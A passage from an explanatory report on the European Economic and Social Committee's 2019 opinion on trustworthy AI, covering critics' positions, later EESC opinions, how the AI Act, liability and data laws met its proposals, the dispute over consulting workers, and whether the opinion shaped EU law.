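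The supplier could voluntarily work through the assessment list, test the system for bias and apply for the business certificate. Unlike a court case, these steps might prevent the discrimination before anybody applies for a job, but they would not compensate a rejected applicant. The supplier's certificate would also show little about how the retailer uses the scores, such as whether a manager looks at low-ranked applications at all.

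### Two other positions from 2019

The Centre for European Policy, a think tank in Freiburg, also found the Commission's approach too general. Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019), in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, argue that companies cannot apply the Guidelines directly and gain no legal certainty from them, because they do not help developers comply with the law. They warn that without a safety standard, companies may play down the risks of their AI to meet their own minimal standards. This warning supports the Committee's case for common tests.

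But they propose a different remedy, mainly more precise guidelines, for example for individual sectors, with concrete examples of how to apply them. They also have more confidence in markets, which they think tend to ensure good data. They want audits to protect companies' proprietary information as far as possible. Their position on redress is close to the Committee's, and they call adequate mechanisms essential for both companies and consumers.

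Gasparotti and Hoffmann also find it unclear whether an AI system improves "societal well-being" if it conducts fairer job interviews but replaces some human resources managers, a problem the recruitment example leaves out. The Committee does not answer this question either, and would presumably leave it to social dialogue. Despite their criticism, Gasparotti and Hoffmann consider the Guidelines a useful first step.

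Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the expert group, was much harsher. In the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, he accused industry of "ethics washing", meaning cultivating ethical debates to delay effective regulation. He objected that the group had given up the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which would have ruled out uses such as lethal autonomous weapons and the social scoring of citizens. He still thought the Guidelines were the best of their kind in the world.

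The Committee treats ethics and law as complementary and does not discuss the danger that one could delay the other. Its approach is open to Metzinger's objection, because companies could keep relying on voluntary codes until the EU decided where new law was necessary. Metzinger started from much the same idea about trust as Samm's group, that only people, not machines, can be trustworthy. The group concluded that Europe should certify trustworthy companies. Metzinger worried more that good AI would help untrustworthy companies behave unethically more effectively.

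## What became of its proposals?

As of December 2026, EU law at least partly meets most of the Committee's main demands. The clearest exception is the business certificate. Employers and unions are still arguing about how far companies must consult workers on AI. There is little evidence, however, that the opinion caused any of the new laws.

The Commission answered the opinion in writing. The EESC's web page lists the reply as "INT/887 European Commission position", but searches have not found the text, so its content is unknown. A later reply to a Committee opinion on AI at work, the European Commission's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026), gives some idea of what it might contain. There, the Commission welcomes that opinion, describes guidelines and consultations that were already under way, and promises to take the recommendations into account. It does not name any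 decision that it changed on the Committee's advice.

### The White Paper and the 2020 opinion

The Commission set out its next steps in a white paper, a document that presents policy options for consultation. It released the paper on 19 February 2020, hoping to encourage businesses to develop AI while ensuring they earn citizens' trust, according to AIhub's *European Commission releases white paper on artificial intelligence* (2020). The Commission announced binding requirements for "high-risk" AI. A system would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector, such as health care or transport, and its use were risky. Recruitment and biometric recognition, which identifies or assesses people from physical features, would count as high-risk in any sector.

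This roughly answered the question of which problems need law, which the Committee had left open in 2019. For less risky AI, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label. It resembled the Committee's business certificate, but companies would have earned it for individual applications, not for the business as a whole.

The Committee responded in its opinion *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (INT/894), adopted on 15 July 2020 by 207 votes to 0 with 6 abstentions. Catelijne Muller, the rapporteur for the 2017 opinion, was rapporteur again. The tone was friendly, but several demands had become more specific. In 2019 the Committee had asked only for "particular attention" to unlimited surveillance of workers. Now it wanted to ban the widespread use of biometric recognition to track, assess or categorise people. It also wanted to keep emotion detection out of workplaces, because no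 sound scientific evidence shows that a machine can read a person's inner state from their face, voice or heart rate.

The Committee also asked the Commission to decide which AI needs binding rules by listing the characteristics that make a use high-risk in any sector, since the two-part test left a loophole for risky uses in low-risk sectors. Advertising is a low-risk sector, for example, but targeted advertising can divide people or discriminate against them, especially during elections. The Committee wanted the high-risk category to include systems for evaluating and dismissing staff as well as recruiting them.

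The Committee later partly corrected its position on testing. In 2019 it had called for certification based on tests, but it now doubted that assessing a system once before release, or even regularly, could guarantee trustworthy AI. It wanted specialists from several fields to keep examining both the technology and the organisations that use it.

The Committee also complained that the Commission had no strategy for the effects of AI on work. Oliver Roethig, regional secretary of the services union federation UNI Europa, had made a similar objection the day after the White Paper came out. Roethig (2020), in *Commission's AI policy*, welcomed the White Paper but said it did not reflect the importance of social dialogue. The Committee said this dialogue must take place before an employer introduces AI, and that employers and unions should negotiate the rules on workers' data. It added that all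 this should follow "applicable national rules and practices", which probably made the text easier for employers to support.

### The law in December 2026

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and imposes transparency duties on some others.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems matter most for the Committee's proposals, and their timetable has been in dispute. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, which would postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The dates in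 force may differ from those proposed and can be found in the consolidated text of the Act.

According to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Committee supported the package's main aims of simplifying the rules and reducing administrative burdens while upholding fundamental rights, though it did not necessarily welcome every delay.

| Proposal in INT/887 | Main legal provisions | Outcome |
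|---|---|---|
| Certification of AI systems | AI Act, Articles 43 and 48 (high-risk timetable) | Met in part |
| Business certificate | None | Not met |
| Human control and emergency stop | AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk timetable) | Met for high-risk systems |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | AI Act, Article 50 (from August 2026) | Largely met |
| Informing and consulting workers | AI Act, Article 26(7) (high-risk timetable); Platform Work Directive (from December 2026) | Met in part |
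| Clear liability rules | Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (from 9 December 2026) | Met in part |
| Control over data from connected devices | Data Act, Articles 3 to 5 (from September 2025) | Largely met |
| Monitoring by equality bodies | AI Act, Article 77; Directives (EU) 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 (from June 2026) | Met in part |
| Measures against malicious use | AI Act, Articles 5 (from February 2025) and 15 (high-risk timetable) | Met in part |
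| International agreement | Council of Europe convention on AI (open for signature since September 2024) | Met in part |

**Certification.** The Act requires companies to assess a high-risk system before they put it on the market. For most of the sensitive uses, including recruitment, they do this themselves. An outside body is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed an outside check. This is less than the word "certification" suggests, but the Committee had not insisted on an outside check. The Act also partly meets the Committee's 2020 position by requiring companies to monitor a high-risk system after its release and assess it again if they change it substantially.

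**The business certificate.** The AI Act creates no certificate for whole companies, and it replaced the White Paper's quality label with voluntary codes of conduct. The Committee wanted to base its certificate on the expert group's assessment list, which the group completed in July 2020. EU Reporter relayed a Commission statement that the group's work would inform the Commission's thinking on AI, but the list remained a self-assessment tool for companies.

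The nearest equivalent is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard against which private certifiers can check a company's procedures for managing AI. A certificate shows that the company has such procedures, but it does not prove compliance with EU law, which the Committee had made a condition.

**Human control.** Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it with a button or a similar procedure. These requirements are very close to the Committee's "freedom to decide differently" and its emergency brake. EU law already required emergency stops on most industrial machines in 2019, so part of the Committee's demand was not new. The Act extends that requirement to software, such as systems that rank job applicants, but only in the high-risk category.

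**Transparency.** The Act requires companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Committee wanted people to have a right to know when a human is secretly doing work they think AI is doing, but the Act does not give them one. It also does not require manufacturers to tell consumers about every product that contains AI.

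**Liability.** The revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It also helps with untraceable faults, which the Committee's industrial change body wanted to address through a "standard liability". A court must presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. Someone injured when a driverless car brakes for no apparent reason would no longer have to find out exactly which component failed.

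The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a biased system cannot use it to claim compensation. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault in such cases. Wiggin's *European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) publishes opinion on EU Commission’s Proposal* reported that the Committee supported the proposal but worried that courts might interpret the rules differently and asked for clear definitions. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* strongly condemned this decision. The proposal would also have required the Commission to review the need for insurance, which was one of the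 Committee's priorities.

**Connected devices.** The Data Act gives users of connected products, including cars, a right to the data these products generate. For instance, a driver can ask the manufacturer to pass the data to an independent garage. Sellers must also explain in advance what data a product will generate. The Act bars the largest platform companies, including Google's parent, from receiving data through the user's right to share it, which partly meets the industrial change body's concern.

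Two directives from 2024 require member states to give equality bodies enough staff and money. The directives also cover discrimination at work on the grounds missing from the Committee's proposal, such as disability and age. Article 77 of the AI Act lets public authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain a company's documentation on many high-risk systems. Equality bodies therefore have better means to examine AI than the Committee asked for, but they have no general duty to monitor it.

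**Malicious use.** The AI Act bans AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting the weaknesses of groups such as children, and it requires high-risk systems to resist data poisoning. It exempts military systems, including the automatic weapons that the Committee listed as a threat.

The Committee wanted an international agreement on AI that would develop technical standards. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature, and the EU signed it the same day. The convention does not develop such standards, and it gives governments considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies. It takes effect only after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The G7 governments agreed in 2023 on a voluntary code of conduct for developers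 of advanced AI.

### The dispute over consulting workers

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but not to consult them. The Platform Work Directive includes consultation, but only for work through digital platforms such as delivery apps. It also gives platform workers information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a chance to contest them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

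Franca Salis-Madinier, the rapporteur of INT/887, tried to close this gap in January 2025 with an opinion on AI at work. According to the EESC's *Pro-worker AI*, a summary of that opinion, the Committee wanted a new EU legal instrument to enforce social dialogue on AI. The instrument would extend rules on algorithmic management (software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work) from platform workers to all workers. Workers' representatives would receive companies' data protection risk assessments, and the duty to consult workers would become stricter for high-risk systems. The Committee mainly argued that existing law does not fully protect workers and that involving them more is one way to reduce the risks.

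The Employers' Group disagreed and tabled a counter-opinion. Its president, Stefano Mallia, said the EU already had a comprehensive legal framework and should enforce it. He argued that changing the rules before companies had implemented them would discourage investment and contradict the EU's promise to cut reporting requirements by 25 per cent. The Employers' Group also noted that only two EU countries were among the top ten in a ranking of national AI strength, according to *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*, a notice from the Bulgarian Industrial Association. The group acknowledged risks such as more stress, closer monitoring and loss of autonomy, but wanted to address them through training and voluntary negotiation under national rules.

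The Committee rejected the counter-opinion by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, and then adopted Salis-Madinier's text by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions, as the EESC reported. Only one member had voted against the same rapporteur's opinion in 2019. The division does not seem to extend to AI policy in general, because a year after the divided vote the Committee adopted its *Apply AI Strategy* (2026), on the uptake of AI in industry and public services, by 212 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions. Employers could accept a general call to consult workers, but many would not accept a new EU law to enforce it.

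Their argument about timing was reasonable in January 2025, when no part of the AI Act yet applied. They could also cite a 2002 directive that already requires larger employers to consult workers on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. But a new scheduling tool or performance score might not count as a substantial change, and better enforcement of the AI Act would not help, since the Act only requires employers to inform workers.

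The Commission leaned towards legislation. On 23 January 2025, its executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu told the Committee's plenary that she was determined to push for new laws on AI at work, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence at work*. On 4 December the Commission began consulting employers and unions on a Quality Jobs Act. The European Parliament was then preparing its own request for legislation, and on 16 December business groups urged it to reject the annex containing the legislative proposals, in Orgalim's *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025).

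The next day, the Parliament adopted its resolution, with recommendations to the Commission. Such a resolution can ask the Commission to propose a law but cannot force it to. The Commission says it replied by letter on 10 March 2026 but does not say what the letter contained.

Later that month the Committee adopted another opinion on AI at work, at the request of the Cypriot presidency of the Council. It called for firm restrictions on emotional tracking and biometric surveillance and argued that employers' existing health and safety duties cover stress from constant monitoring (EESC, 2026). In July the Commission opened a second round of consultation on the Quality Jobs Act. Agence Europe's *‘AI’ at work, access to employment, inequalities* reported that the Commission also planned a group of experts to study the effects of AI on the labour market.

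At the end of November, Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal, including a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, support such a law but consider consultation too weak. They argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed, so unions should be able to bargain over its introduction and design. They also want employers to remain responsible for software they buy, which would partly settle the question of responsibility that INT/887 left open.

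Aloisi and De Stefano cite a survey in which 42 per cent of small and medium-sized EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management. They also cite an experiment by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing productivity gains. Three firms are too few to be conclusive, but the result is evidence against the fear that consultation makes AI less profitable. If the Commission adopts the proposal, the Parliament and the Council must still agree on it before employers have any new duties.

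### Did the opinion influence the law?

The order of events makes it unlikely that INT/887 had a decisive influence. The Commission under Jean-Claude Juncker had no plans for a law on AI before its term ended in 2019, as the senior official Roberto Viola told members of the Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *Roberto Viola defends Commission’s strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*. Juncker's successor, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in July 2019 to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first hundred days in office. The Committee adopted INT/887 three months after that promise, so it could have influenced the content of a law but not the initial decision to propose one.

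In its 2020 opinion, the EESC was pleased that the Commission "takes up many of the recommendations from earlier EESC opinions" and from the expert group. This is the Committee's own assessment, and it does not specify which opinions or recommendations it means. The preamble to the AI Act cites a later Committee opinion, from September 2021, on the proposal for the Act, which the Treaty required the legislators to consult the Committee about. The preamble also refers to the expert group's Guidelines and their seven principles. INT/887 comments on the same seven requirements, so it would resemble the Act in many places even if the Act's drafters had not read it.

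The evidence of influence is stronger for the Committee's earlier work. According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, a paper Muller published in June 2017 served as a basis for the Commission's AI strategy of April 2018. Muller also became a member of the expert group, so she could promote her ideas there directly. Both facts suggest that some of the Committee's ideas reached the Commission before 2019, but neither is evidence that INT/887 had any influence.

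The Committee's most distinctive proposals would be the best evidence of its influence, because many other organisations were also calling for transparency, human oversight and clear liability. The EU did not adopt the most distinctive one, the business certificate. The duty to inform workers did become law, but it was missing from the Commission's 2021 proposal. The Parliament added it along with a duty to consult workers, which was dropped in negotiations with the Council. The ban on emotion recognition at work, which the Committee had requested in 2020, was also missing from the Commission's proposal and was added during the legislative process. The Committee may have had some influence in the Parliament, but trade unions and digital rights groups were lobbying for similar changes.
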